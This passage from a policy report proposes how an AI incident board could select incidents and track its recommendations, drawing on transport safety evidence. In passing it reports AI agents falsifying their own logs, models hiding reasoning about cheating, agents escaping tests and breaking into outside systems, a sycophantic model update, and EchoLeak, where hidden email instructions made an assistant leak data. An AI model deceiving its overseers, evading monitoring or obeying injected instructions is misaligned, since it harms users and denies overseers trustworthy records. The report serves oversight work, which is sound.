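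Another failure is asking for something the recipient cannot or need not do. *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations* (Cedergren, 2013) examined feedback on 105 Swedish railway recommendations about six months after each report. Recipients had completed 12%, started work on 43% and made plans for 27%. Six months is a short time, so the 12% is weak evidence of how willing they were to act.

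The other 18%, or 19 recommendations, had led to no action or plans. The regulator's feedback described nine as outside the recipient's role and ten as irrelevant or already covered. In one case, carriages had rolled away because staff did not know the location well enough to secure them. The investigators asked the regulator to ensure that train companies checked their staff's competence, and the regulator replied that it already did. It complained that such reports did not explain how its own work had contributed to the accident. Saying that it already does what is asked is convenient for a regulator, but investigators make this answer easier to give when they find fault with a company and then address the recommendation to someone else.

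Cedergren also found that the recommendation was described as "considered" in nearly all the feedback, even when nobody planned to act on it. Readers need to see the reasons behind that label, as they do with the "Closed" status in Britain.

Investigators can also ask for too little. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* analysed 1,006 recommendations from 300 healthcare investigations. Only 6% of the strength ratings were "strong", and 43% were "weak", a group that includes training and education. Interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators in *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) suggest one reason. Many investigations stopped at causes that already had a practical remedy. A board that works this way could have a very high acceptance rate for its recommendations without addressing the main danger.

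Macrae (2025), in *Why safety recommendations don't (always) work*, warns that large numbers of recommendations from many sources can overwhelm the people who have to respond. At the Dutch companies, planned actions got lost among those from other investigations and audits, and staff did what they had time and money for, often quick fixes. The FAA may cope with 33 recommendations from one accident, but a small AI company might not.

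The list therefore needs four additions: incidents that nobody reports, recommendations that do not fit the recipient, remedies that are too weak, and too many requests at once. It may still be incomplete. *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents* (Drupsteen-Sint, 2014), a thesis, reviewed the literature and found little research on what happens after an investigation. Its focus groups in industry and construction blamed lack of time, fear of the consequences, fixed beliefs, lack of knowledge and lack of urgency. Better procedures alone would not remove most of these obstacles.

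### Whether adopted changes prevent accidents

Some of the best evidence comes from the rules on devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. According to the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), the agency first required them on large airliners in 1974, after studies and NTSB recommendations. It left out turboprops because people thought their pilots could recover more quickly. Later investigations found otherwise, and in 1992 the FAA extended the rule to turboprops with ten or more passenger seats.

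In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The plane had the required ground-proximity warning device, but the warning came too late. The NTSB asked the FAA to examine a newer system that gives much earlier warnings, and the FAA made it compulsory in its 2000 rule. Two government studies had examined crashes of this type from 1985 to 1995 and estimated that the newer system could have prevented 95–100% of them.

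These crashes have since become much rarer. NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems* cites an Airbus study in which the airline rate fell from 0.18 per million flight hours in 1999 to 0.02 in 2019. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts the fatal rate 87% lower for the generation of airliners that introduced the newer warnings than for the previous one. But those aircraft also introduced electronic displays and flight management computers, so the warnings don't explain all of the improvement. Nor is it all due to the NTSB, since the Flight Safety Foundation notes that the FAA ordered the first devices before the report on a crash near Washington's Dulles airport came out.

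The evidence for positive train control is thinner. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* credits the system with helping to reduce the most catastrophic accidents, and reports that the overall train accident rate has fallen 31% since 2005. Most of that period came before the system was complete. The accidents it can prevent were also rare, so even perfect train control would hardly change the overall rate.

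*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of hospital investigations, found no agreement on how to judge whether recommendations work. There is good evidence that some engineering changes aimed at one well-understood type of accident work, but nobody has shown that the average recommendation prevents accidents, however often recipients accept it.

### Where AI differs from transport

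An airliner design can stay in service for decades, but a developer can change an AI model within weeks, and a small change can matter a lot. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The next month, a change to the standing instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A board that takes a year to report may be explaining a model that nobody uses any more. This strengthens the case for issuing urgent recommendations before the final report. It also makes advice about how a company tests its changes more useful than advice about one model.

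Software is also much easier to repair than a railway. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct every copy at once, so it has less excuse for the long deadlines common in transport. But an inadequate fix spreads just as quickly, as Waymo's school bus recall suggests, so checking that a change works is even more important for AI than for transport.

A developer that fixes its model cannot force the update on people who have downloaded the model and run it themselves, and its competitors' models may have the same weakness. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes letting a government agency require all relevant developers to make a change. Transport boards rely on regulators to require changes.

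Evidence is less dependable too. Pilots cannot rewrite a flight data recorder, but a company can delete an agent's logs, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour, so an agent's explanation may be less reliable than a pilot's. The transport lesson that near misses are easy to study therefore applies less well to AI, and protecting records early matters more. Investigators should also compare an agent's account with records from the tools and websites it used.

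Some AI harms, unlike a crash, leave no obvious scene to investigate. Richards and colleagues have a category for people who encounter an AI system only because they want something else, such as a job. A rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision, and a single rejection would not meet any investigation trigger based on deaths or damage. Such triggers are therefore less useful for AI than for transport, and the lesson from Washington, that investigators should look at many small events together, matters more.

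The cause of an AI incident can also lie inside a model, where even its developer may struggle to find it. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes "which had looked beneficial individually" had combined to make GPT-4o flatter its users. Ortega wrote in 2025 that no tool could reliably explain why a model gave a particular output.

This makes it harder to name one probable cause, as the NTSB does, but it hinders prevention less. After the Darien collision, the NTSB could recommend a study of automatic control without knowing why the driver had kept going. If a developer gives AI investigators access to the model, they can also rerun the events, as METR proposes, which rail investigators can't do with a train driver.

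Publishing a report on a plane crash seldom helps anyone cause another, but a detailed account of a hack might help someone repeat it. An early public report on the Australian Medicare breach, for example, could have shown criminals the way into a portal that was still vulnerable. This risk weakens the case for following the transport practice of publishing the full findings as soon as they are ready, since the owner needs time to repair the system first. It also strengthens the case for independent investigation, because somebody has to decide what to leave out. Readers cannot check whether security required OpenAI's cuts to the outside report on the Hugging Face attack.

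## Selection criteria and a follow-up register for AI incidents

Researchers have proposed rules for reporting AI incidents, preserving evidence and making developers fix the causes, but they have written much less about which incidents to investigate and how to track the results. The selection rule and follow-up register below are new proposals to fill that gap. They draw on the transport boards' experience but are untested, and their scores and time limits are illustrative.

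### Published proposals

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. Two would widen reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing or internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. Kara also wants lawmakers to specify what data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing agents. Such tracing could have helped Epoch AI after the attempted exploits on its website.

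The other three recommendations cover independent investigation, legal protection for candid reports, and follow-up to make sure developers fix failures and share the lessons. Somebody still has to decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an earlier proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also calls for an independent investigation agency. The proposal would combine mandatory and voluntary reports with a channel for the public. Outsiders can notice problems that a developer misses or doesn't disclose, as the Austin school district did with Waymo's cars.

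Ezell and colleagues set out the evidence that investigators of AI agents need:

- **Activity logs:** the instructions an agent received, the information it read, its written reasoning and its actions.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact model version, a record of recent changes and, in serious cases, access to the model so that investigators can rerun events.
- **Tool information:** which tools the agent could use, what it tried to do with them and what errors occurred.

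Developers would put the less sensitive material in their first report and keep the rest for investigators. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a standard period, and for longer if the agent does risky work such as handling money. They recommend practices similar to those of Anthropic, which kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules.

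Thirty days is too short a time to keep test records when nobody notices an incident as it happens. Anthropic found its model's false tip to Philadelphia police about two months after the model sent it, so a 30-day limit would have erased the evidence. Six months would have covered both that delay and the delay before OpenAI recorded the Australian Medicare breach.

### Whether recommendations should be binding

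Ortega wants a government agency to have the power to order safety changes. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose risks such as helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. The developer would have to tell the agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could then investigate the cause and make every relevant developer improve its safety procedures.

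This definition is easier to apply than one based on what "could plausibly" cause harm, because the developer has already written down what its model should not be able to do. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, although Ortega says it could be extended to internal ones. It would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes mainly to a model used only inside the company. Ortega also leaves open which incidents the agency should investigate.

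The main argument for binding orders is that recipients can ignore recommendations, as Tesla did after the Williston crash. An order can also reach every developer whose model has the same weakness. Ortega points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which investigates incidents and changes the rules. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the commission stationed at least two of its staff at every nuclear plant.

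However, engineers may speak less freely to investigators who can impose expensive changes on their employer. A board that gives orders would also have to weigh costs as regulators do, and the NTSB's request for positive train control would probably have failed that test. The causes of an AI model's behaviour are often uncertain, so an order could be mistaken, and everyone would still have to obey it. Orders can also be slow. According to Ortega, the nuclear commission issued its new fire rules in 1980, five years after the fire that prompted them.

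In Ortega's aviation example, the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules, which supports a similar split for AI. An AI board should issue non-binding recommendations, but recipients should have to reply. The board could refer its most important recommendations to a regulator, which would have 90 days to order the change or publish its reasons for refusing. The regulator would need suitable powers, which Congress could add to one of the 2026 bills, such as the FRONTIER Act described in *Congress moves at tech pace*.

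### Fixed triggers

The first part of the proposed selection rule is a list of events that the board must investigate:

1. A death or serious injury to which an AI system probably contributed, unless another safety board is investigating it.
2. An AI agent entering, without permission, a computer system that belongs to someone other than its operator.
3. An agent disabling or deceiving its safety monitoring, or continuing after an instruction to stop, except in a test designed to provoke this.
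4. Three or more similar near misses within a year, at one developer or several.
5. A repeat of an incident after the board has closed a recommendation meant to prevent it.

The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would both meet the second condition, whatever damage they did. The criteria include near misses, following *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

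The fourth condition is meant to catch clusters like the one near Washington. It could also have applied to OpenAI's three warning signs between late May and 5 July. Anyone who had connected those signs would have had reason to investigate six days before the break-in began, but connecting them would have required the company's records to be in one place.

Triggers can easily require more investigations than a board can carry out, as the NTSB's railroad duties do. The AI board should be free to handle a triggered case as a short desk study, or to combine several cases with the same cause. It should publish its reasons whenever it leaves a triggered case uninvestigated.

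Some incidents, such as the takeover of the German wiki, will not fit the list. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts there. If anyone could post on the wiki, the takeover would not clearly meet the second trigger.

### Scoring the other reports

The board would score every other report from 1 to 5 on four factors and multiply the scores.

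| Factor | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential severity | Negligible harm | Many deaths or nationwide disruption |
| Likelihood of recurrence | Very unlikely | Already happening repeatedly |
| How widely the weakness is shared | One installation | Most developers or users |
| Learning per unit of effort | Cause already clear, or evidence very hard to get | Cause unknown, and good evidence easy to get |

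Potential severity is the worst harm that could plausibly have followed if one or two circumstances had been different. Multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because investigating an incident is a poor use of time when there is little to learn from it, even if the harm was serious.

The table below applies the method to four real incidents: the fake nude images at a New Jersey high school, the OpenAI alert of 27 June 2026 about agents on a message board, EchoLeak, and the false tip to Philadelphia police. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. According to Ezell and colleagues, an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

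| Incident | Actual harm | Potential harm | Recurrence | Shared weakness | Learning | Total using actual harm | Total using potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images at school | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| OpenAI, 27 June | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 | 240 |
| EchoLeak | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 | 160 |
| False police tip | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 54 |

A board with time for two cases would choose the school and OpenAI cases if it scored actual harm, but the OpenAI and EchoLeak cases if it scored potential harm. Scoring potential harm moves the school case from first place to third, even though its victims suffered more than anyone in the other three cases. That is uncomfortable, but the cause of the school incident was fairly clear, and the police, the school and lawmakers were better placed to respond. The board should pass such a case to them.

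Small changes in the scores can change which case ranks first. Knowing what happened in July makes it easier to give the 27 June event a 4 for potential harm. Its 5 for recurrence also depends on the sightings in May, which the staff on duty may not have known about. A 3 for recurrence would reduce its total from 240 to 144. If studying the apps that make fake nude images could teach investigators something new, the school case might deserve a 2 for learning, which would double its total to 150. With both changes, EchoLeak would lead with 160, and the three cases would be almost level.

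The board should treat reports with close total scores as tied. Two people should score each report separately, and the board should publish the scores of the cases it turns down.

### A random sample

Scorers can have blind spots, so the board should also choose 20 low-scoring reports a year at random and give each a short investigation. The AI Incident Database has been adding about 590 incidents a year, so 20 would be roughly 3%. Australia's transport board allowed 13 working days for a short investigation. At that rate, the sample would take 260 working days, slightly more than a year's work for one investigator.

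Suppose one in ten low-scoring reports conceals a serious weakness. The chance that a sample of 20 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If only one in fifty cases has a hidden weakness, the chance that a sample of 20 includes at least one falls to 33%. The sample is good at finding common mistakes in the scoring but will often miss rare ones. Even if all 20 cases turned out to be minor, the true share with a hidden weakness could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

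A sample of public reports misses undisclosed incidents, so some of the 20 should come from developers' internal records. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses.

OpenAI has begun to disclose more of its own cases. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to disclose. Reviewing a random sample from its complete internal list of incidents would show whether it was leaving out anything important.

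### What the register records

The register would have a separate entry for each recipient of each recommendation. Most of its fields address problems that transport or cyber boards have already had.

| Field | Why the register needs it |
|---|---|
| The hazard, and the result the board wants | Network Rail could satisfy a request for a review without removing the risk |
| Recipient, person responsible and any new owner | Uber agreed to sell its self-driving business little more than a year after the NTSB's report |
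| Dates for reply and completion, including the original dates | Later deadlines can hide how long the work has taken |
| The recipient's latest reply | "Considered" and "closed" do not show whether anything changed |
| A measure of progress | Miles of track equipped would have shown how little train control existed in 2008 |
| Status, with reasons | Outsiders need to know why the board accepted or rejected a response |
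| Proof of completion, and who checked it | Microsoft was the only source for its progress on the cyber board's advice |
| Any objection from the investigators | Britain's public rail register shows no concern about the Salisbury recommendations |
| Earlier versions and later incidents | A reworded request can hide an old refusal, and a repeat can show that a fix failed |

Each entry would have one of these statuses:

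| Status | Meaning | Effect on the acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting reply | The recipient still has time to answer | None |
| No reply | The deadline for an answer has passed | None until closure |
| In progress | The recipient has agreed to act by a stated date | None |
| Overdue | That date has passed | None until closure |
| Done, unverified | The recipient says the work is finished | None |
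| Closed, verified | An independent check found that the change is in place and works | Raises it |
| Closed, refused or not done | The recipient would not act, or the board has given up waiting | Lowers it |
| Withdrawn | The board made a mistake, or events overtook the request | None |
| Reopened | A similar incident happened after closure | Cancels the earlier success |

Recipients would have 30 days to reply, or three days if the recommendation was urgent. The usual 90-day limit in transport is too long for a company that can change its software within hours. The reply would give a completion date, normally within 90 days for software that the developer runs itself and within a year for other changes. The board could grant more time if the work proved harder than expected, as it did for the railroads, but it would have to publish the reason.

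The regulator could verify companies' changes, and the board or another independent body would verify the regulator's own. The verifier should test the changes against the original incident and variations of it that the company has not seen. A second check about six months later would help catch fixes that do not last.

A similar incident within three years would automatically reopen a closed recommendation. The board would then have 30 days to close it again if the cause turned out to be different. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and caused similar harm. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, so a fix for the first could work and still not prevent the second.

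The board would publish its acceptance rate alongside cohort rates after one and three years. Suppose it issued 40 recommendations in 2027, and within a year of issue recipients had verifiably carried out 20 and refused four, leaving 16 open. The acceptance rate would be 83% (20 of the 24 closed), but the one-year cohort rate would be 50% (20 of the 40 issued). A reworded recommendation would keep its original date and any refusal, so the board could not improve its figures by reissuing it.

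### Two of OpenAI's commitments in the register

The plan in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report shows how entries might look.

| Field | Pausing suspicious activity | Stopping tests across the company |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | After the most severe alerts, pause the activity unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm | Build a tool to find and stop tests by type of work, agent or task |
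| Published | 26 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
| Person responsible | Not named | Not named |
| Completion date | None given | None given; the 90-day default would be 24 November 2026 |
| Status in August 2026 | Done, unverified | In progress |
| Proof needed | Times of all severe alerts and pauses, and results of unannounced drills | A drill in which an outsider chooses a kind of test and times the shutdown |
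| Reason to reopen after closure | An agent keeps running for more than 30 minutes after an unresolved severe alert | Staff cannot stop a dangerous test with the tool |

OpenAI is also working on a system to end tests automatically if staff do not answer an alert "within a short period of time". The register would need to give a specific time limit, because an auditor cannot check whether a company has met an undefined one.

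The register should label these entries as tasks OpenAI set for itself, and the board should leave them out of its acceptance rate. Otherwise a developer could raise the rate by promising work it had almost finished.

One of OpenAI's promises, made on 5 September, was to publish a disclosure framework in the coming weeks, and it did so 11 days later. A verifier could confirm publication in minutes, but checking whether OpenAI follows the framework would take much longer and require the company's internal records.

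### Cost and legal liability

Britain's rail investigators sort nearly 500 notifications a year on a budget of about £6.1 million. That is not far below the number of incidents the AI Incident Database records each year. Most rich countries could afford an AI board of that size, though AI specialists may cost more than rail inspectors, and investigations can need a lot of computing, as the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues did.

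Developers would have to pay for storing logs and answering recommendations. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, so the board should limit each investigation to a few priority recommendations for each recipient. Making the recommended changes could cost much more. Because the recommendations would not be binding, a developer or regulator could refuse one that cost too much, but it would have to publish its reasons.

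Companies may also hold back information for fear of lawsuits. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

The protection should cover a company's report to the board and its employees' interviews, but courts should still be able to obtain the original logs. Victims would then have much the same evidence as they would without the board. A company that hid an incident or deleted records would lose the protection. Some lawyers would still advise their clients to report as little as possible, which is another reason to randomly sample internal records.

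### Secrecy, gaming and capture

Even when security requires some details to stay secret, the register could show that a recommendation exists, who received it and whether it is overdue. The board, rather than the recipient, should decide what to withhold and set a date for reviewing each decision. It could publish the details of a software flaw once someone has verified the repair.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share sensitive information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement suggests that secrecy need not prevent companies from warning one another, but its details are unclear and outsiders cannot tell how often companies use it.

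Customers' privacy is harder to reconcile with investigation. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic let some approved customers use their models without the company storing any data by default. If an agent caused harm under this arrangement, investigators might never find out why. Developers could refuse this option to customers whose agents do high-risk work.

Companies can try to game any published rule. Ortega acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible in their national security cases, since each claim could produce a reportable incident. As one remedy, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Under the scoring rule, a company might describe a near miss as trivial. The board should therefore do the scoring itself,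 with access to the logs, and compare the company's reports with the random sample.

The board could also inflate its own figures by recommending easy changes. Publishing two rates would not prevent this. An outside auditor should regularly review a sample of recommendations and judge whether they were strong enough to remove the hazard.

The board will also need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would investigate. METR faced a similar conflict in its Hugging Face investigation. Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of that investigation more alarming than the details of the attack in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The board would be much harder to influence if it had full-time staff with no financial ties to AI companies, a legal right to evidence, and a budget that does not come from developers.

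Who runs the reporting system also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares systems run by regulators with those run by other government agencies. The AI board should be independent of the regulator, as transport safety boards are.

A hostile government could close the board even if it were independent of companies. The law should require a second public body, such as the national audit office, to hold a copy of the register and take over the tracking if the board closes, a duty that nobody had for the Cyber Safety Review Board.
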